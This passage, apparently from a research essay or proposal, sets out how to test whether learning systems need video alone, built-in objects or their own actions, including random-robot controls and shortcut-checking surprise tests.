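If video is enough, a learner that only watches video should catch up with the others as the hours of video increase. If objects must be built in, that learner should level off while one that also gets object outlines keeps improving. If a learner must choose its own actions, one that acts should beat one that watches and is told the actions, even though both have the same information. If those two do equally well and both beat the learner that gets only video, the advantage comes from knowing which actions caused which results.

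The actor might also help every watcher by choosing informative actions. The researchers could measure this by training another copy on video from a robot that moves at random.

All the learners should then take surprise tests that control for shortcuts and try new types of puzzle, with only a few attempts at each. The researchers could also make dark boxes heavier than pale ones during training and reverse this in the tests to see whether a learner had relied on colour. They would need to check beforehand that the tests are easy enough for at least one learner to beat chance. Otherwise, the results could be as hard to interpret as the comparison between SAYCam and internet video.
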